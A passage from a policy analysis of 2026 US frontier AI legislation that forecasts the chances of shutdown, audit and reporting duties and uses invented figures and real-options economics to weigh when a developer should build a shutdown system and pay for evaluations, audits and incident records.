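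Early votes deserve less weight than they usually get. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill on data centres' electricity costs that passed the House by 417 to 3 in September. Senate Democrats then blocked it when a 57–43 vote fell short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. In Utah, a frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

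Committee calendars are more useful for ruling out early dates than for predicting actual ones. In September Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November. He thought pieces of the wider AI package could reach a floor vote in December, Saxena reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. Planners can reasonably treat a sponsor's date as the earliest plausible one. But a calendar can't rule out a sudden rush once legislators agree, since Colorado went from a new bill to a signed law in 13 days.

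The change of control in January is probably the most important evidence. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. But they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the Senate. The Associated Press notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and if every member votes, Democrats will be 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The new majority therefore makes hearings and House passage much more likely, but it raises a strict bill's chance of becoming law by less.

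Committee rivalries could also slow a bill. Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join the House with a federal agenda that includes independently verified safety standards.

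Experts mostly forecast these bills' chances in words rather than probabilities, which makes the forecasts hard to use. Nat Purser, who directs US policy for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that there was "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". That could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance, and Purser's employer favors one outcome. In June the newsletter Transformer ran the headline "The best AI bill yet may not get far" about the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft's sponsors introduced its safety part as a bill seven weeks later, but nobody can judge whether the headline was wrong because "far" is undefined.

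A developer can test its own forecasts by writing down probabilities and scoring them afterwards. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose that in June 2026 two analysts estimated the chance that a member of Congress would introduce a shutdown bill by the end of the year. If one did, the analyst who said 5% would score (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and the one who said 30% would score 0.49. One question is too few to judge either analyst, but twenty or thirty would show whether the company's policy team is habitually too confident.

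The forecast should include shocks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a marked shift in the policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April, and the July breaches produced another. If two such events in 11 months reflect a steady random rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 18 months is 1 − e^(−2 × 18/11), or about 96%. At half that rate, it is still about 80%. The calculation is crude because it picks out the two events in hindsight, but it suggests that another incident would not by itself be very surprising. Neither of the 2026 shocks has yet led to a new federal statute.

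### Four scenarios for the next 18 months

The scenarios below run to early June 2028, and their probabilities are invented for the worked examples. Each one describes the federal law enacted by then:

- No new federal law on frontier AI: 35%
- Incident reporting and outside audits: 15%
- Reporting, audits and a shutdown duty: 35%
- Reporting, audits, a shutdown duty and approval before release: 15%

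The chance of a shutdown duty is 50%, the sum of the chances of the last two scenarios. Every scenario with a new law includes reporting and audits, so the chance of those duties is 65%. Real laws will not match these packages exactly. For example, if Congress passed only the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would face reporting and shutdown duties but no new federal audit.

The 65% chance of some new law is high given the base rates. Multiplying an 80% chance that both chambers agree on a bill by an 80% chance that the president then signs it gives roughly that figure. The signature is the more doubtful step. If the chance of a signature were 50%, the chance of a new law would fall to 40%.

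The scenarios also assume that a new law would probably include a shutdown duty. They put the chance of a new law at 65%, and the chance of one with a shutdown duty at 50%. Support from members of both parties is the best reason for that assumption. The strongest reason to doubt it is that only one of the main federal bills would directly require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. A developer that gives more weight to the state bills might assume that a new law would have an even chance of including the duty, which would lower the overall chance of a shutdown duty from 50% to about 33%.

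A rule requiring approval before release gets a low probability because the June order ruled out compulsory licensing. The probability isn't negligible, because Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises the administration's current approach.

These are probabilities of enactment, and the duties could take effect much later. If the president signed a law on 1 July 2027, the shutdown rule would be due on 29 September under the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable. Under the July FRONTIER timetable, a large developer would need its framework and auditor by 1 July 2028; most SAFE AI measures would start around January 2029. A shutdown duty is less likely than an audit duty but could arrive nine months sooner. Agencies can miss deadlines, so each duty needs a late estimate as well as the statutory date.

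Restrictions by executive order need a separate line because they could occur under any of the four scenarios. One export-control order in a year is too little evidence to estimate a reliable rate, but after June, entering zero would be a mistake.

### Revising the figures after an event

Suppose the developer watches whether the House Homeland Security Committee approves a shutdown bill, with votes from both parties, by 30 April 2027. It first estimates how likely that vote would be under each scenario. The invented estimates are 20% if there will be no new law, 20% if the law will cover only reporting and audits, 60% if it will add a shutdown duty, and 40% if it will also require approval before release. The last figure is lower because a broader bill might go through another committee.

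Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the chance of the vote under that scenario. The four products are 0.07, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.06, which add up to 0.37. Dividing each product by 0.37 gives the new probabilities. If April ends without a vote, the same calculation uses the chances of no vote, which are 80%, 80%, 40% and 60%.

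| Scenario | Now | If the committee approves the bill | If it has not done so by 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new federal law | 35% | 19% | 44% |
| Reporting and audits | 15% | 8% | 19% |
| Reporting, audits and shutdown | 35% | 57% | 22% |
| Reporting, audits, shutdown and approval before release | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| *Chance of a shutdown duty* | *50%* | *73%* | *37%* |

The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding. The chance of a shutdown duty rises by 23 percentage points after a vote and falls by 13 without one. The fall is easy to miss because nobody announces that a committee has done nothing, so a developer that revises its figures only when there is news will increasingly expect every bill to pass.

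The size of the change depends heavily on how often committees approve bills that later fail. Given the Utah bill's unopposed committee vote, 20% may be too low for the two scenarios without a shutdown duty. At 40%, the same vote would raise the chance of the duty only from 50% to 57%. The developer should also count the vote only once, because press coverage, a statement from the sponsor and a law firm's alert about the vote are not separate evidence.

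## Deciding whether to build now, wait or build in stages

Before deciding whether to build a shutdown system this year, a developer that sees a 50% chance of a shutdown duty also has to estimate how much money it would lose if the duty never came, and how much more the same work would cost in a hurry. Most safety engineering is what economists call irreversible investment, because the company cannot get its money back by selling what it has built. A developer can rent out spare computers, but nobody will buy shutdown software that fits only another company's model.

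When spending is irreversible, a company may gain by delaying it until it knows more. That gain is called the option value of waiting, after the financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a set price and can be left to lapse if the price falls. A company that could build something holds a similar right, and uses it up by building. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) bases a general theory of corporate investment on this analogy. It describes the information a company waits for as better but never complete, so a developer that holds out for certainty will probably wait too long.

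### Why a worthwhile project can be worth delaying

Suppose a company could build a secure testing facility for $10 million and rent it to AI developers. (All the figures are invented.) The facility will be worth $16 million if Congress requires outside testing and $6 million if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. The average value is $11 million, so building now brings an expected gain of $1 million.

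Now suppose that Congress will decide within a year, and that building then would cost $11 million. The company could wait and build only if the law passes. It would gain $5 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $2.5 million on average. Waiting is better by $1.5 million, even though building now is also profitable on average. But if building next year would cost more than $14 million, the company should build now.

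*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) analyses this trade-off. The working-paper version (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that a company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the testing facility, the cost of delay is the $1 million rise in price. The chance of a mistake is 50%, and its size is $5 million, because the company would own something worth $6 million that costs $11 million to build at next year's price. Half of $5 million is $2.5 million, which is more than the cost of delay, so the company should wait.

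This rule does not depend on the size of the good outcome. If the facility were worth $30 million after a law passed, building now would gain $8 million on average and waiting $9.5 million. Waiting would still be ahead by $1.5 million, because the company would own the facility in the good case either way. But if the facility's value in the bad case fell from $6 million to $4 million, the advantage of waiting would grow to $2.5 million. Bernanke proves that only the bad outcomes matter for timing, and that this holds whether investors like risk or avoid it.

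The penalties in a bill are a reason to build early only to the extent that a late start could make a developer miss the deadline. A developer that waits and still meets the deadline for a shutdown duty never pays the fines, even if they are as high as $2 million a day.

Very harsh rules may discourage spending on compliance. Farzin and Kort (1998), in *Pollution Abatement Investment when Environmental Regulation is Uncertain*, modelled a firm that can invest in cleaner production before a pollution tax rises. A higher tax encouraged the investment only up to a certain rate. An AI developer might likewise withdraw a model rather than pay for controls on it, though that seems unlikely when the model earns $480 million a year and the controls cost $20 million.

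Waiting also makes sense only if useful information will arrive soon. Bernanke points out that uncertainty has no effect on the investment decision if nothing is likely to reduce it in the near future. A company that decided in 2022 to put off its incident-reporting work until the CIRCIA rule was final would still have been waiting in November 2026.

In Bernanke's longest example, energy exporters unexpectedly form a cartel, and investors in an economy that imports energy can buy machines that use a lot of it or machines that save it. While investors expect the cartel to collapse, they keep buying the first kind. As it survives, they become unsure and buy neither, although both would earn a positive return. Once the cartel looks permanent, they put all their accumulated resources into energy-saving machines at once. Developers waiting for the same vote in Congress could likewise all end up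 hiring in the same few months.

The value of waiting depends on the project. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel used simulations to find that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. Copying that ratio into a safety budget would be unwise because they assumed that benefits and costs change continuously, whereas a shutdown law would arrive all at once, with a deadline.

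Electric utilities offer a closer comparison, since they build for years without knowing how regulators will treat the finished plant. In *Capital Investment Strategies under Uncertain Regulation*, Teisberg (1993) modelled a utility whose regulator might restrict its profits and losses unequally. The model explained why utilities had been delaying investment or choosing smaller plants that they could finish sooner. In *An Option Valuation Analysis of Investment Choices by a Regulated Firm*, Teisberg (1994) valued the option to delay or abandon construction. A utility had reason to invest less but finish quickly if its regulator might not let it recover its financing costs during construction.

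A small first step is more attractive to an AI developer than it was to the utility, because the developer may be building something that no law ever requires, while a utility knows that it will sell electricity.

### A shutdown system in one step or two

The invented developer from the earlier examples could build a complete shutdown system now for $12 million. If a rule then came, the developer would have to redo 30% of the work for another $3.6 million. It could instead wait and, if a rule came, rush to build the system for $20 million. Or it could build in stages, spending $3 million now on the parts that almost any rule would need and $10 million more if a rule came.

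A shutdown system also prevents some harm before any law applies. The developer values that benefit at $2 million for the first stage and $5 million for the complete system. The $5 million is the expected saving from cutting the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point.

| $ million | Build now | Wait | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost now | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Further cost if a rule comes | 3.6 | 20 | 10 |
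| Expected cost at a 50% chance | 13.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected harm prevented meanwhile | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| *Expected cost after subtracting that benefit* | *8.8* | *10* | *6* |

Building in stages is cheapest whether or not the developer counts the harm prevented. Waiting is $3.8 million cheaper than building now if the developer considers only the cost of compliance, but building now is better by $1.2 million if it also counts the harm prevented.

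If *p* is the probability that a rule comes, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 12 + 3.6*p* for building now, 20*p* for waiting and 3 + 10*p* for building in stages. Building now and waiting cost the same when 12 + 3.6*p* = 20*p*, which gives *p* = 12/16.4, or about 73%. Subtracting the $5 million benefit from the cost of building now changes the equation to 7 + 3.6*p* = 20*p* and lowers the break-even probability to about 43%.

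Bernanke's decision rule gives the same result. If a safety rule comes, waiting raises the cost from $15.6 million to $20 million, so at a 50% chance the expected cost of delay is $2.2 million. If no rule comes, building now wastes $12 million, an expected loss of $6 million. The developer should therefore wait. Adding $5 million of preventable harm raises the expected cost of delay to $7.2 million, which is more than the expected loss from building now, so the developer should build.

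After subtracting the harm prevented, building now costs less than building in stages only if 7 + 3.6*p* is less than 1 + 10*p*, which requires the chance of a rule, *p*, to be above about 94%. Without that benefit, building now always costs more. Even if the rule were certain, the complete system would cost $15.6 million after rework, against $13 million in stages, because the developer would do most of the staged work after reading the rule. Building in stages also costs less than waiting if the chance of a rule is above 30%, or above 10% with the benefit. The next table shows how the expected costs change with the chance of a rule, after subtracting the harm prevented.

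| Chance of a rule | Build now | Wait | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.4M | $2.0M | $2.0M |
| 33% | $8.2M | $6.6M | $4.3M |
| 50% | $8.8M | $10.0M | $6.0M |
| 73% | $9.6M | $14.6M | $8.3M |
| 94% | $10.4M | $18.8M | $10.4M |

The developer should base its decision on the chance of a rule that covers it, which may be lower than the chance of any rule. If a law has a 50% chance of passing, and the developer has an 80% chance of being over the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold when the law takes effect, the chance that the developer will have to comply is 40%. That is below the 43% break-even point, so waiting would be about $0.4 million cheaper than building now. Building in stages would still be cheapest.

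The $10 million for the second stage is probably the most optimistic figure in the example, because the developer would have to do that work under the same legal deadline that makes a complete rush build cost $20 million. But at a 50% chance, building now would be cheaper only if the second stage cost more than $15.6 million.

The deadline could matter more than the price. Suppose a rush build finished four days late and the regulator imposed the maximum fine of $2 million for each day. Waiting would then cost $28 million if the rule came, or $14 million on average, which is slightly more than the cost of building now, even before counting harm. A developer considering waiting should therefore ask its engineers how long the work would take with unlimited money, since adding people does not speed up some kinds of testing.

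Adding interest to the example would slightly favour waiting, and adding yearly upkeep would favour it more. The example also leaves out any harm the system would prevent after the planning period if no rule comes, and counting that would favour building.

### Whether to wait for a committee vote

A developer does not need to wait until 30 April, when it will know whether a House committee has approved a shutdown bill, before spending the first $3 million. On the figures used earlier, approval would raise the chance of a shutdown duty to 73%, and no approval would lower it to 37%. Building in stages is cheapest in both cases, so the committee's decision would not change the developer's choice.

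The vote would matter if the developer could not divide the work. At 73% it should build, and at 37% it should wait. The chance of a vote is 37%, so deciding in April has an expected cost of about $8.2 million, compared with $8.8 million for building in December. The option to wait is therefore worth about $640,000. But if the harm prevented is spread evenly over the 18 months to June 2028, building in April would lose five months of protection, worth about $1.4 million. The 37% chance of that loss reduces the option's value to roughly $120,000, which a manager could reasonably ignore.

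A first stage can also produce information that waiting can't. A team that tries to cut off one customer's access may discover that it takes an hour or disconnects other customers too. Bernanke mentions learning by doing as a possible reason to invest under uncertainty, although his model leaves it out. He also mentions a firm deciding whether to buy today's computers or wait for better ones. Similarly, a shutdown system for today's model may not suit its successor, which is another reason to keep the first stage small.

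### How companies in other industries behaved

The theory explains when a company should wait, but the best evidence on whether companies actually do comes from industries other than AI.

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared individual companies' capital investment with an index of US policy uncertainty. The index is based partly on the number of newspaper articles containing words about economic uncertainty, according to the University of Arizona (2017), where Ion works. Companies invested less when the index was high. The link was significantly stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse and for those that depended more on government spending.

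The difference between companies is stronger evidence than the overall drop. Policy uncertainty often rises in bad economic times, when most companies cut investment anyway, but a general slump would not so readily explain why irreversibility matters. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2016) found the same pattern in acquisitions. Companies made fewer of them when policy was uncertain, especially those that would be hard to undo. Uncertainty about regulation had one of the strongest effects.

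These results probably predict how AI developers will behave, because safety software is hard to resell and some developers depend on government contracts. The results are a much weaker guide to what developers should do. A new rule usually threatens the value of a factory, but it creates much of the value of a shutdown system. A company that postpones a factory also loses mainly its own profits, while one that postpones a safety control leaves other people at risk.

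Szudejko (2016) notes in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* that uncertainty can cause companies to cancel investments as well as delay them. A safety manager should worry about this because a budget line that the company has postponed twice is easy to delete.

German power companies behaved differently. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied how they made investment decisions under the European Union's carbon trading scheme while its future rules were unclear. The case study covered companies with 80% of the country's power generation, so it did not look only at a few enthusiasts. The companies did not necessarily postpone their investments, and Hoffmann and colleagues traced this to three motives:

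- securing resources that would give them an advantage over competitors
- making use of complementary resources
- easing pressure from outside institutions

An AI developer could have the same three reasons to invest early. It might hire scarce evaluation staff before its rivals do, add a shutdown control to monitoring software it already runs, or respond to a customer that wants a kill-switch clause. But a shutdown system earns little directly and the bill that would require it may never pass, whereas a new power station earns money under almost any carbon price and the German trading scheme was already law. The German case shows that unsettled rules need not stop investment, but not that the companies that went ahead did better than they would have by waiting.

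Medical devices provide the clearest numbers on the cost of going first. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first device of each new type with the devices that followed it, using the Food and Drug Administration's complete record of approvals for the highest-risk devices. That record begins after Congress gave the agency authority over devices in 1976 (Stern, 2013). The first entrant spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months, compared with 21 for the next company. Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

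According to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, the delay arose because the agency was unsure how to assess the evidence and companies were unsure what to submit. The novelty of the technology had little to do with it. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the agency later published guidance and found that approval times for subsequent entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Smaller companies seem to have avoided going first, since the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

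For drug companies, by contrast, earlier studies found that going first helped with regulators. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern's explanation that drugs are relatively uniform and have been regulated for decades. Frontier AI looks more like devices, because developers and regulators have not settled how to test for many dangerous abilities. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear paperwork to medical software in Europe. It describes lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups.

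Stern's figures apply most directly to proposals for approval or review before release. If a review took 30 days for most models and 34% longer for the first, the invented developer would wait about ten extra days to sell a new model. At the earlier rate of $1.3 million a day, the wait would postpone about $13 million of revenue, more than the complete shutdown system costs. A firm limit on review length would reduce this risk.

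The figures are less relevant to a shutdown duty, because the developer could keep selling its model while it built the system. In both cases written guidance saves time, but the AI Kill Switch Act's voluntary standards would arrive too late for developers to wait for them. Stern suggests that device companies work with the regulator before they apply, to help it write the standards. An AI developer could spend part of its first $3 million in the same way, helping to shape the rule and learning what it was likely to require.

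### Three objections to waiting

A developer that waits for Congress to pass a law accepts the risk that incidents like the Hugging Face breach will harm people in the meantime. In the worked example, that risk alone makes building now better than waiting.

A defender of waiting could reply that the risk of harm justifies only the work that reduces it. Some of the $12 million would pay for features that satisfy a regulator but protect nobody, and other safety work might do more good for the same money. The example partly supports this reply, because the first $3 million prevents $2 million of expected harm, or about 67 cents per dollar, while the other $9 million prevents only $3 million, or about 33 cents per dollar. The risk of harm is therefore a stronger reason to start with the most protective parts than to build everything.

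But this reply depends on the harm estimates, the least reliable numbers in the example. A company may count only its own losses, such as lost customers and legal claims, and leave out harm to others that it never has to pay for. If the true benefits were twice as large, $10 million for the complete system and $4 million for the first stage, building now would cost an average of $3.8 million and building in stages $4 million. The break-even chance between the two would fall from 94% to 47%. A company that wants to wait can justify it by keeping its harm estimate low. The estimate should therefore probably not come from the people who have to meet the budget.

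Another objection is that skilled staff and auditors may be scarce later. If a bill passes, every company it covers will need similar engineers within the same few months, as in Bernanke's story of the sudden rush into energy-saving machines. A developer that has already hired will have an advantage.

The example already includes the cost of scarcity in the extra $8 million for the rush build, so a planner who adds a separate allowance for it would count it twice. Hiring now may also be expensive, because a smaller developer looking for an auditor this month is competing with the White House Accord's signatories, some of the richest buyers in the industry. More auditors may enter the market next year.

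Scarcity could still be worse than the developer expects. If enactment doubled the price of all later work, including rework and the second stage, building now would be slightly cheaper than building in stages. After subtracting the harm prevented, the average cost would be $10.6 million for building now, $11 million for building in stages and $20 million for waiting. If prices rose by only half, building in stages would be cheaper than building now, at $8.5 million against $9.7 million. A developer that fears a shortage can protect itself without building the whole system, by training a few engineers now or paying an outside firm a retainer to reserve time.

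The last objection is that courts may judge a developer by what it could have done, whether or not a statute required it. The standard American example is a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. No law required tugs to carry receivers and few owners supplied them, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, said in a 1947 case that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A developer that had not built an affordable way to stop its model could therefore lose a lawsuit even if every shutdown bill had failed.

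It is unclear how courts would apply this reasoning to frontier models. The formula can also protect a developer, since it does not require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. On the invented figures, the complete system costs $12 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so a court that accepted both numbers would not call the developer careless for not building it. The first stage is a closer case because it costs $3 million and prevents $2 million of harm. But a court would also count harm to outsiders, and if that raised the first stage's benefit above $3 million, the developer would have no good defense under the formula for not building it.

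The developer's own planning documents could become evidence in such a case. A memo that recommends waiting "until Congress decides" and contains no estimate of harm would help the plaintiff. The developer would be in a stronger position if it had recorded the options it compared, the harm it expected from each, and its reasons for building the most protective parts first.

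## Paying for evaluations, audits and incident reports

Evaluation reporting is the easier of the two main budget items to start early. State and European rules already require large developers to assess their models, publish their findings and report incidents, so a new federal law would mostly add outside audits and another set of forms. A developer first chooses the risks to test for, then runs the tests, records them, has an outsider check them, publishes the results and reports whatever goes wrong. The rules agree closely on some of these steps but leave others largely unspecified.

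### Choosing the risks and the passing mark

The table compares the risks that developers or reviewers are to look for under four texts. Its sources are Kodama and Chen for both California and the EU's Code of Practice, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives for the FRONTIER Act, and MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act.

| Risk | California SB 53 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act, July text | American AI Security Act |
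|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escaping its developer's or user's control | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Harmful manipulation of people | – | Yes | – | – |

Tests for weapons and cyberattacks are useful under every text, so they should get most of the money. A developer that sells in Europe also needs tests for harmful manipulation, such as whether a model can talk people into acting against their own interests. None of the American texts in the table lists that risk.

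The texts agree much less on how bad a result has to be before a developer must act. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but it sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to a California Assembly analysis. The July FRONTIER text also lets developers choose their own thresholds, within minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write later. The SAFE AI Act would instead require models to meet safety standards set by the government, Hashim and colleagues report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

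A developer can reduce the risk of having to repeat evaluations by recording measurements instead of verdicts. Suppose novices complete 12 of 40 steps in a laboratory task with the model's help and 9 without it. Staff can compare those numbers with whatever threshold a regulator later picks, but they may have to run the test again if they recorded only "passed".

### Running the tests

The EU Code describes good test conditions in the most detail. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators should have enough computing power, staff, documentation and access to the model. Where security allows, that access may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with most safeguards removed. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Independent outside evaluators should also test each new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer".

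Those 20 days could cost more than the evaluators. At the earlier rate of $1.3 million a day, leaving the invented developer's finished model idle for four weeks would postpone about $36 million of revenue. American environmental reviews show a similar imbalance between fees and delay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government report that put the average environmental impact statement at 1,675 days and between $250,000 and $2 million. An AI developer can avoid most of the delay by letting outside evaluators start while its own staff are still preparing the product, though it will then have to repeat some tests on the final version.

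The number of test rounds matters as much as the price of each. The July FRONTIER text would require a public report for every new model and every "substantial modification". A new feature or a new way for customers to fine-tune the model could count as a substantial modification if it calls for a fresh risk assessment. Commerce would have 180 days to write the criteria. Suppose the invented developer releases one new model and six updates a year, and a full round of tests costs $500,000 in computing. It would need three rounds, costing $1.5 million, if two of the updates count as substantial, and seven rounds, costing $3.5 million, if all six do.

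Developers also have to start testing before a model earns revenue. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

After July's breaches, a contract with an outside evaluator should also name a person to check that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and to recheck it after every change.

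### Keeping one record

The main design choice is whether to prepare each regulator's report separately or have staff fill in every form from one detailed record of every test and incident. One record is usually better because the rules mostly require the same facts in a different arrangement.

California has already accepted a version of this. Many developers publish a system card with each model, describing the model, its tests and its risks. Developers can include SB 53's transparency report in that card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers whose cards already disclose the required information would count as complying. The July FRONTIER text would require much the same content in a machine-readable format, so a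 database that generates the card is a safer purchase than a card written by hand.

For a test, the record should hold:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on
- the test materials and a description of the environment
- the raw results and the threshold in use at the time
- the names of those who ran the test and those who reviewed it

For an incident, it should hold:

- when anyone first noticed something wrong, and when staff knew enough to believe it was serious
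- what the model did, and whether it did so inside a test
- any harm to people, property or outside systems, and any access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- what the company did in response, with times

Incident records should contain facts that can be used on every regulator's form, such as "The agent opened a connection to an outside server at 02:14." Legal conclusions such as "loss of control" belong on the individual forms, because two regulators might define them differently.

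The developer should also keep records for the longest period that any text requires. EU signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years. The July FRONTIER text would make a large developer keep each full audit report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. Keeping an old test runnable costs more than storing a report. The very largest developers may need to keep their old tests runnable, since Commerce could order an extra assessment of them to reproduce earlier findings.

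### Paying an outsider to check

Illinois became the first state to require a yearly outside audit when its governor signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The FRONTIER Act would add a federal audit requirement for large developers and a more demanding one for very large developers.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER audit, July text | FRONTIER IVO assessment, July text |
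|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with the state law? | Has it substantially complied with its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's risk controls good enough? |
| First due | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce licenses the first available IVO |
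| If the developer qualifies later | 90 days after it qualifies | 90 days after it qualifies | 90 days after it qualifies |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety.

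Because the FRONTIER audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, a developer with a vague one could pass fairly easily, at least until Commerce's minimum requirements applied. A detailed framework gives the auditor more to check, which raises the price. Suppose an auditor charges $5,000 a day and needs two days for each promise in the framework, plus 60 days for internal controls and the report. With these invented figures, an audit of 40 promises would cost $700,000, and an audit of 120 would cost $1.5 million. The extra cost doesn't justify writing a vague framework, because an outsider who checks 120 specific promises learns much more about the company's safety. But it is a good reason to decide, before publishing each promise, what evidence will show that the company kept it.

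Both FRONTIER checks have independence rules. For the audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read sensitive material on the premises. The developer therefore has to pay for a secure room and staff to answer questions, as well as for the auditor.

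The largest developers would have 14 days after each IVO report to tell the IVO how they will fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to judge the reply. A report to Commerce would be due by day 30. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would issue a supplemental report, and the developer would have seven days to reply to the IVO and 21 to reply to Commerce. With at least two regular reports a year, a developer would spend at least 60 days a year in these response periods. It would need permanent staff to handle them, because each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

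Nobody can hire a licensed IVO yet, because the law that would license them does not exist. If the president signed the July text on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December 2027, so the duty to hire an IVO could not normally begin before late December 2028. It could easily begin later, because the new office would have other work to do. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists tasks that include reviewing incident reports, registering developers and setting up several other systems within the same 180 days.

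Verifiers may also have few customers, since *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. To attract verifiers, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits. An auditor that a developer hires today could still fail the independence test later, especially if most of its income comes from AI companies.

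The audits promised in the White House Accord may be valuable, but there is a limit to how much they can count towards a future law, because no federal rule yet defines what auditors must examine. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill would have the National Security Agency examine the model along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. A developer could supply much of that information from its single record, but a private auditor's certificate would not replace the review.

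California may move before Congress does. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations from the governor that would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators. The recommendations are not law, but the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor has promised to follow through. The invented developer is too small for a federal IVO, so a continuing assessment could be more likely to come from a state version.

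### Publishing the results

Publication comes with several deadlines, even though it looks like the cheapest step. Under both Illinois law and the July FRONTIER text, a developer must publish a summary of each audit, with a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish any change to their framework and the reasons for it, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The July FRONTIER text has a similar rule for major changes.

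Redaction takes skilled staff time because the company has to justify what it removes. The July FRONTIER text would let a developer withhold trade secrets, security details and similar material, but the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for at least five years and send Commerce the full version. Drafting the public and full versions together saves work, because an engineer can mark sensitive passages while writing the record and a lawyer can then review the marks.

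Errors cost a company more than redactions. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER text would prohibit knowingly inaccurate statements in a model's public report, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company should therefore keep a record of what the writer knew when it published the report.

### Reporting incidents on the shortest clock

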